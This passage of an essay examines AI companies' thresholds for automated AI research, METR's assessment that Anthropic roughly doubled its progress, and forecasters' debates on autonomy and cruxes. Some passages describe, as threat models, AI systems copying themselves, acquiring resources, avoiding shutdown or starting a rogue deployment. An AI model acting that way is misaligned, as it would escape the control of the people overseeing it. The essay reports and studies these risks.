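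| Anthropic, acceleration | Any | Any amount | Double the rate of progress, plausibly in large part from automation | Trend likely to bring more acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Any | Any amount | Substantially faster progress, such as double | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | All work of any team improving AI | None | Full automation at similar cost | Implied by replacement |
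| AI Futures Project, automated coder | All of a project's coding | People may choose the experiments | Replaces the programmers | Implied by replacement |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | All AI research | None | Replaces the researchers | Implied by replacement |
| METR, research automation | Speeding up AI researchers | Under a tenth of the former time | More than ten times as fast | High enough to need little checking |
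| METR, self-sustaining system | Getting and keeping resources | None, and people may oppose it | Keeps running | Very high |

The thresholds that allow the most human help are the least informative about autonomy. For example, Anthropic could meet its acceleration threshold with agents that never work alone for more than an hour, if enough of them helped enough people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

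METR's report of November 5, 2026, is the closest thing so far to an outside test of one of these thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put in the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees over eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

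METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
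| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

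METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". The pace of progress therefore seems to have roughly doubled while people were still essential to the research.

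Anthropic's threshold requires the rate to be double what the company would expect without significant AI contributions. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would now be about 1.2. The actual rate would be only 1.6 times as high, so on these central figures Anthropic falls short. METR's Cotra read the report and the policy differently, and Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

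METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

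The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. More precise measurement might do so, but Anthropic had to decide without it.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind that conclusion. Even publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

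### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share offering that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both can be true because the card assesses one model, while the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

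The policy allows acting on a forecast because benchmark trends reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A forecast avoids that delay but is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, or the size or date of the expected acceleration.

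### One system measured against every line

Suppose a system can write, debug and run any experiment a researcher specifies, including jobs that would take a person three days. But it proposes poor experiments, so people choose what to try and review the results. OpenAI described its own agents in similar terms in September.

The system meets OpenAI's definition of a research intern and probably reaches the High level of the company's 2025 framework. If it needs no programmers to check its code, it is also an automated coder. Because it can't choose a research direction, it is neither an automated AI researcher nor a superhuman one, and it fails Anthropic's substitution test and Google DeepMind's automation test.

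The agent's effect on research speed depends on how researchers spend their time. If coding and running experiments used to take 60% of a researcher's day, and instructing the agent takes a tenth as long, what used to be a day's work now takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 days, making the researcher about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agent needed no instructions at all, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast, far below METR's tenfold threshold.

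The acceleration thresholds could overstate or understate progress. Researchers who work 2.2 times as fast don't produce 2.2 times the progress if they have to wait for the same limited supply of chips. But experiments that take less effort could lead to discoveries that researchers would not otherwise have had time to look for. The system's coding skill also doesn't show whether it could sustain itself without people, since it has only worked with their cooperation.

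### Narrow skill and self-assessment

One objection is that a company can cross a threshold with AI that has only a narrow skill. In the example, excellent coding is enough to reach several milestones whose names suggest much broader ability. The usual reply is that safety thresholds are about consequences. Anthropic explains that faster AI research alone could make all the other dangers in its policy arrive very quickly, even if the systems responsible can do nothing else. That justifies using the threshold to trigger safeguards, but it is a weak reason to treat crossing it as evidence of general autonomy, especially where people may give unlimited help.

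A second objection is that companies judge their own results. OpenAI decided what counted as a research intern and then announced that it had built one, which brought it good publicity. A safety threshold gives a company the opposite incentive, because crossing it brings extra costs and scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, criticizing, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, made a similar complaint in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

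Companies can also change what they commit to doing when a model reaches a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 policy, it separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. At the AI research threshold, its plans include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and doing ambitious security research. Anthropic says it made the change because if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

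Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence that companies won't always deny crossing an inconvenient threshold, although it appeared in a prospectus, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early. Outside review is a better safeguard, and Anthropic's policy calls for it. METR's work with Anthropic shows that a reviewer can publicly contradict a company, but also how much the reviewer depends on that company. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

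## The argument from longer tasks to general autonomy

The strictest of these thresholds require AI systems that can run long projects without people. Forecasters who expect such systems soon often start from METR's measurements of task length. Their reasoning has four premises, the last of which draws the conclusion:

1. The length of the checkable tasks that agents complete is growing exponentially.
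2. Success on these tasks shows the general skills that make up autonomy, such as planning and recovering from mistakes.
3. The skills that these tasks don't test are improving at a similar pace, or developers can make up for them with large numbers of attempts or a little human direction.
4. Systems that can run long projects unaided will therefore arrive near the date that the trend implies.

METR's data support the first premise well, and few people in the debate reject it. But the premise alone implies only that agents will finish longer tasks like METR's. Most of the disagreement is about whether an agent that can do those tasks could also do work such as running a month-long project for a sales team.

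*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, lists three possibilities, at least one of which must be true: AI systems could master the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the fast pace of progress could end in 2026 or 2027, or AI that can do almost any cognitive task could arrive in the late 2020s. The post predicted a slowdown. METR's November measurements don't show one yet, which makes the other two possibilities more likely.

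### How the AI Futures Project uses task length

The AI Futures Project accepts the first premise and has worked out its consequences in the most detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation with three stages.

The first stage predicts when AI will take over all of an AI company's coding. The simulation extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that an automated coder would supposedly need. It ties the horizon to effective compute (the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms) rather than to time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies can't add chips as fast as before, and faster if AI tools speed up research.

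The second stage covers research taste. An automated coder can set up any experiment quickly, but the company still has a limited supply of chips, so progress depends on how much it learns from each experiment. The simulation estimates how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

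In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves until they match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also get harder to find. With the median settings from December 2025, better taste alone would not have kept progress accelerating, because each doubling of research speed would have taken 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before.

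The project therefore infers from long coding tasks that AI will automate AI research, and that automated researchers will then supply whatever abilities are still missing. It doesn't infer directly from those tasks that an agent could run a sales team. This replaces the third premise with a claim about what automated research can achieve. The project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

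The first stage is also weak because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. If horizons double every four months, going from one month to 100 years would take about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

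The shape of the curve matters even more. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the project prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Ten doublings of four months each take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more time, ten take 64 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing this setting can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests using more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds people up.

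By August, the project had moved in that direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and gave uplift the most weight. In the simple version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

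This method's result depends less on the chosen threshold. Requiring an uplift of 10 gives 16 months, and requiring 32 gives 25 months. But uplift is much harder to measure than task length. The estimates come largely from people judging their own speed, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs.

The project changed its view again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their simple forecasts extend trends in research taste, uplift and the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, and none extrapolates task length. Errors in METR's chart would therefore do limited damage to this forecast, and less than errors in the largely redacted assessment of Anthropic.

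### Reliability, context and slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They describe a series of steps, each with its own limit on speed: researchers improve the methods, companies then build products with them, and people and organizations adopt the products and reorganize their work.

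They reject the second premise because benchmarks tend to test what is easy to measure. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a system can practice law, and a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. They also doubt the third premise. Much of what a job requires is unwritten knowledge inside organizations, which developers can obtain only by deploying their systems there. Where mistakes have serious consequences, deployment will be slow.

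Slow adoption doesn't by itself conflict with the fourth premise. An AI company could have a system that runs long projects alone even if most hospitals and banks don't use it. But adoption matters if a system can acquire that ability only through use. For example, an agent can't learn how a hospital handles unusual cases until some hospital lets it handle a few.

This objection applies least to AI research, where the company that develops the agent also uses it, keeps records of everything it does, and can tolerate many of its mistakes. The AI Futures Project's focus on research is therefore a reasonable response to Narayanan and Kapoor, though it leaves open how well the results would apply in hospitals.

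In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published the article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides thought AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon but might still fail regularly at mundane human tasks. A perfect score on METR's current suite should therefore not change either side's view much.

### Learning on the job

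Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get normal humanlike labor out of language models, not because managers were too old-fashioned. He attributed this difficulty to the models' inability to get better at a job by doing it.

A company's video editor is much more useful after six months than on the first day. By then the editor knows which jokes the audience likes, how the boss wants the captions, and which past experiments failed. But a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent loses whatever it works out during a session unless the scaffold saves it. Learning on the job, or continual learning, means getting better at a particular job, and staying better, through ordinary experience rather than special training built by a developer.

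Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it odd that some people expected human-like AI soon and were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for web browsing and Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a system that learns like a person were close. However, a company that wants to sell a product this year has a reason to train it on Excel now, even if it expects a better learner in two years, so the spending is only weak evidence of when the companies expect such a learner.

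Patel's example of a biologist is more convincing. The biologist thought AI would struggle with part of her recent work, deciding from slides whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem that would be easy to train for. Patel agreed, but pointed out that a job is full of small judgments like this one, many of them particular to one laboratory. Building a training pipeline for each wouldn't be worthwhile, and human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

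According to Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), practice requires being able to start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Few parts of a job meet these conditions. A salesperson who offends a client can't replay the call a thousand times, but that one call may be enough to keep them from making the same mistake again.

### Notes, memory and retraining

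The simplest substitute is for the agent to write down what it has learned and read the notes the next day. Patel argues against this by comparing it to teaching the saxophone by having each student play until the first mistake, then write instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. He argues that no student could play well from reading the instructions, however good they became. Mowshowitz is less skeptical in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and suggests that stored memories or light retraining could be a partial substitute.

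How much notes help an agent depends on what it has to learn. They work well for facts, such as which regions the company merged in May, and fairly well for preferences that someone can state. They work badly for skills that people can't put into words, such as recognizing a macrophage. Unlike the saxophone students, though, an agent is already a skilled worker before it reads any notes. It is more like a professional saxophonist, who could learn a lot from notes about one band's habits.

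Patel considered a second substitute in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. People often say that new employees take six months or more to become productive, so perhaps those six months could fit into the model's context window. A worker who takes in 150 words a minute would hear or read nine million words, or roughly 12 million tokens, in six months of about 1,000 working hours. A window of one million tokens would hold about two weeks of this, not counting anything the worker saw.

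Most of those words aren't worth keeping, so an agent might manage with a much smaller window. But it also has to use the information in the window. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, longer prompts made a small model less accurate even when the steps were the same. An agent with six months of records might therefore overlook the relevant email even when it is in context.

A developer could also retrain the model regularly on its recent work. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers of this, including catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older skills. Kokotajlo is more optimistic. He considers continual learning and data efficiency (learning from few examples) the two most plausible limits of current methods, but suggests that AI companies could make up for them by having a model learn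 from all of its deployed copies at once, giving it very large file systems as memory, and updating it regularly.

Learning from many copies can produce experience quickly. If 10,000 copies each work for one hour, together they gain about as many hours of experience as a person works in five years. This should help most with problems that recur in many workplaces. It helps less with problems particular to one company, because nearly all of the copies work elsewhere.

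Longer benchmark tasks should provide better evidence on this question. A newcomer given a month-long task spends much of that time learning how the project works. An agent that succeeds at such tasks must have learned this too, or found another way to do without that knowledge. The second premise therefore becomes more plausible as tasks get longer, provided the long tasks contain something to learn.

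### Games without instructions

Interactive tests measure a small part of learning on the job. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The agent has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on later levels. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

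At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading AI models scored below 1%. The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets only about 1% for it. A very low score can therefore result from slow learning as well as a complete failure to learn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since March, so the launch scores are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

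In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on November 24, Patel (2026) still names the speed at which people master unfamiliar video games as one of the key differences between them and current AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by next year. Even if Erdil is right, the difference Patel describes could remain, since an agent might beat every game but need far more practice than a person.

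A low score on such games would count against the idea of fitting a job into the context window, because an agent that can't learn a simple game from an hour of its own recent actions is unlikely to learn a job from six months of records. A high score would be less informative, because games give immediate feedback and have short histories. An agent could play them very well and still be unable to remember in June what a client told it in January.

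### Why Patel no longer expects a long delay

Patel (2026) still believes that models lack basic learning abilities, but he no longer expects this to hold AI back for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AIs could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that the systems those AIs build would then acquire the abilities today's models lack.

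Mathematics changed his mind. AI systems have solved famous problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although Ord argues there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, and will use them without a theory of why they work.

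Patel's historical example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He says AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier. Patel thinks persistence and wide knowledge are enough to find many such combinations of existing ideas, and that AI systems have plenty of both.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that raising a system's score on a measure is the easy part. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can't game, which takes data and practice environments. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. He also cited a study he had funded, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better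 designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which they could do without expertise in any other field.

This is a good answer for improvements to the current kind of model, but it is less convincing for an ability that the current kind lacks. A model can get better at predicting text for years without becoming able to learn a job. How quickly a model masters a new video game is a closer measure, but developers who train directly for it may produce a system that is good at new video games and little else, which is the problem Wu described.

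### Staying on target

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, rejects the second premise for a different reason. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis argued that language models solve problems by applying memorized templates, whereas genuine agency requires staying on target even when a problem becomes very complex in terms of those templates. Ruthenis also argued that people overestimate the models because they fill in much of the meaning themselves when they read a loose answer, as in a brainstorming session. Ruthenis expected the models to become more useful but not generally intelligent, and thought general intelligence would need a different approach, which would probably be found in the 2030s.

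In an August 2026 survey, Akinrele and colleagues made the related claim that most current systems react to prompts instead of keeping stable goals from one interaction to the next, and that their memory sits outside the model. They reviewed earlier research and didn't measure how often the newest agents lose track of a goal. It is also unclear why the location of the memory should matter, since an agent may pursue a goal just as steadily if a scaffold keeps the goal in a file and puts it into every prompt.

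The recent proofs are stronger evidence against Ruthenis's claim. A system that works on an open problem for 88 hours and solves it has kept to its goal through a long argument that nobody had written before. A defender could reply that mathematics lets a system check many of its steps and discard mistakes before building on them. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to work in which errors go unnoticed for a long time.

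Others think the missing ability is originating ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate on LessWrong, one side holds that the question of general AI is whether a system can do this. It is hard to say what observation would count against this view, because almost any new result combines older ideas to some extent.

### Banning the word "agency"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to separate disputes about words from disputes about facts. He uses an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side, so that the tree is always between them. The question is whether the man goes around the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once everyone agrees on that, they can only disagree about the meaning of "around".

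Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and have both sides restate their views without it. If they still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If no such disagreement remains, the dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for concepts so basic that people have no other words for them.

Willison (2025) describes a dispute that this test resolves. In October 2025, Willison, a programmer and writer, accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The next day, Karpathy told Patel that it would more likely be a decade of agents. Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern that a company could hire, while Willison used it to mean a model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. If they dropped the word, both could agree that by 2025 such models did useful work but couldn't take an employee's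 place.

The larger positions also look different when their holders can't use "agency" or "autonomy":

| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company will soon do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Most organizations will take many years to hand long projects over to AI |
| Patel | Current models won't improve at a job over six months as a person would, but AI research will fix this by 2030 |
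| Ruthenis | Language models will drift off course in long work that doesn't reveal their mistakes |

Several of these predictions can be true together. If one AI company replaced its researchers next year while hospitals took decades to reorganize, the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor would both be right about the next few years. Patel's complaint about current models is compatible with the project's forecast, since Kokotajlo doubts that AI research requires human-like learning. Ruthenis's prediction is harder to reconcile with that forecast, because a research project can go wrong for weeks before anyone notices, and a system that drifts off course could not replace the researchers who catch such mistakes.

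Erdil and Kokotajlo, who debated on Patel's podcast in November, also still have a factual disagreement. Patel had expected more of an argument, but found that they mainly differed on how likely an intelligence explosion is to make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The gap is not enormous, since evidence four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%.

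### Whether the gains are "only" better coding

The same test helps with the claim that recent progress is only better coding and not a gain in agency. Without the word "agency", the claim could mean that AI has improved only where a program can check the work. That is false if it allows no exceptions, because agents also improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge animations, architectural drawings and other freelance work. Agents often do such work by writing code, so someone could still call it coding. But then "coding" would cover a large part of what people do on computers, and "only" would no longer limit the claim very much.

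A more modest version is that agents have become much better at carrying out work than at deciding what work to do. The evidence on research taste mostly supports this. This claim conflicts with the second premise, but not with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which already treats coding and taste as separate skills.

The claim could also mean that better coding won't lead to anything fundamentally different. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) holds a view of this kind in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. Experiments will then be far easier, but he doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to be worth more because they will be so easy to carry out.

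Patel and Lambert therefore make nearly the same prediction about engineering. They disagree about the third premise's claim on volume, that a huge number of cheap experiments can replace a good idea. Patel's transformer example is weaker support for this claim than it seems, because people choosing it already know which pieces to combine. Most of the pieces were available years before anyone combined them, but a researcher in 2015 would have faced thousands of other combinations that looked just as promising, and could not have afforded to test them all at a useful size.

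## What forecasters predicted, and which results would narrow their disagreement

Patel and Lambert disagree about how far many cheap attempts can replace good ideas, which experiments can test. For many other disputes about AI, nobody has worked out what evidence would settle them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for such evidence together.

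### The 2023 search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a practically permanent collapse of the population or the world economy. The 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well.

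Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and in one-on-one video calls. In each call, both people summarized the other's view and then suggested possible cruxes. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions. Most were ten-minute exercises, and four were hour-long. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

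The groups hardly converged. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI, not the debate. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

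The question that stood out as a crux for both sides was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

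### How to score a crux

A good crux should reduce the disagreement that people expect to have once they know the answer. Suppose A puts a risk at 30% and B puts it at 5%, and they consider some test:

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Chance that the test says yes | 2/3 | 1/6 | |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Risk estimate after a no | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

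Their chances of a yes average 5/12, or about 42%. The expected gap after the test is therefore 5/12 × 20 + 7/12 × 8 = 13 points, so the test would remove about half of their disagreement.

The expected gap shrinks only because A and B expect different results. If B accepted A's chance of 2/3, B's risk estimate would rise from 5% to 14% before anyone ran the test. In general, each person's current estimate is the average of their estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each is. If two people agree on those chances, and the same person has the higher estimate after either result, the expected gap equals the current gap, however much the result would change their estimates.

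Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a real pair from the study, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change but Yael's would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought METR was unlikely to find them, with Blake putting the chance at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. If that chance is set at a combined 22%, the expected gap between their risk estimates shrinks by only a little over one percentage point, or about 5%. This was the typical result for the best crux in the study.

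The study combines the two people's probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds instead of a simple average. For A and B, that would give 39% instead of 42% and leave the expected gap at about 13 points. The study's main score also uses logarithms, because a skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has changed their mind a lot, even though the change is less than one percentage point.

### What has happened to the 2023 questions

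The question about dangerous abilities stays open until the end of 2030. METR found in 2026 that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but this isn't enough to resolve the question as "yes" because it doesn't show that the agents could have kept one going.

Another 2023 question was whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. This seems to have happened already, because in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The median skeptic, though less worried about AI, had given this a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant.

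By the participants' own estimates, though, the proof should do little to change either group's view of the risk. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned participants' median was slightly lower with a solution than without one.

The groups agreed on other abilities too. They gave 65% and 70% chances that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and both gave about a 90% chance that it would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic predicted 2450.

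For each group, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and concerned participants from a change among five well-known alignment researchers. A change among the researchers would probably widen the gap between the groups, since it wouldn't affect the median skeptic at all. People may reasonably expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but relying on them means a test result could have little effect until someone they trust accepts it.

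### Month-long research projects

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that bears more directly on the dispute about autonomy. The researchers asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

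| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. The groups disagreed about what it would mean if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters thought this would make threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

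METR concluded that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Success would do so, but a failure could widen the gap. Suppose both groups gave success a 20% chance. To be consistent with their current estimates, the superforecasters would have to lower their estimate to 5.5% after a failure, while the experts would stay at about 20%. The gap would grow from 12 points to about 14, and the expected gap across both outcomes would still be 12. The projects are a good crux in the sense above only if the groups disagree about whether AI will succeed at them.

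Even after threefold or tenfold acceleration, the groups would disagree widely about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Most experts took threefold acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The medians are imprecise because the survey had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

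The institute has since run a larger survey, in which various kinds of experts chose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. A critic objected that respondents who expected none of the three scenarios still had to pick one.

### Predictions that reality has tested

Several forecasters have published numbers that can now be checked. Cotra made predictions for 2026 in January and revised one in March. METR's staff answered a rough internal poll around the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling.

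| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for very fast progress: 50% time horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| AI 2027: best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey of forecasters: the same score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| METR staff: time horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026 | 29% chance | About 40 hours by November |
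| Cotra, January: time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Cotra, March: the same | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours by November |

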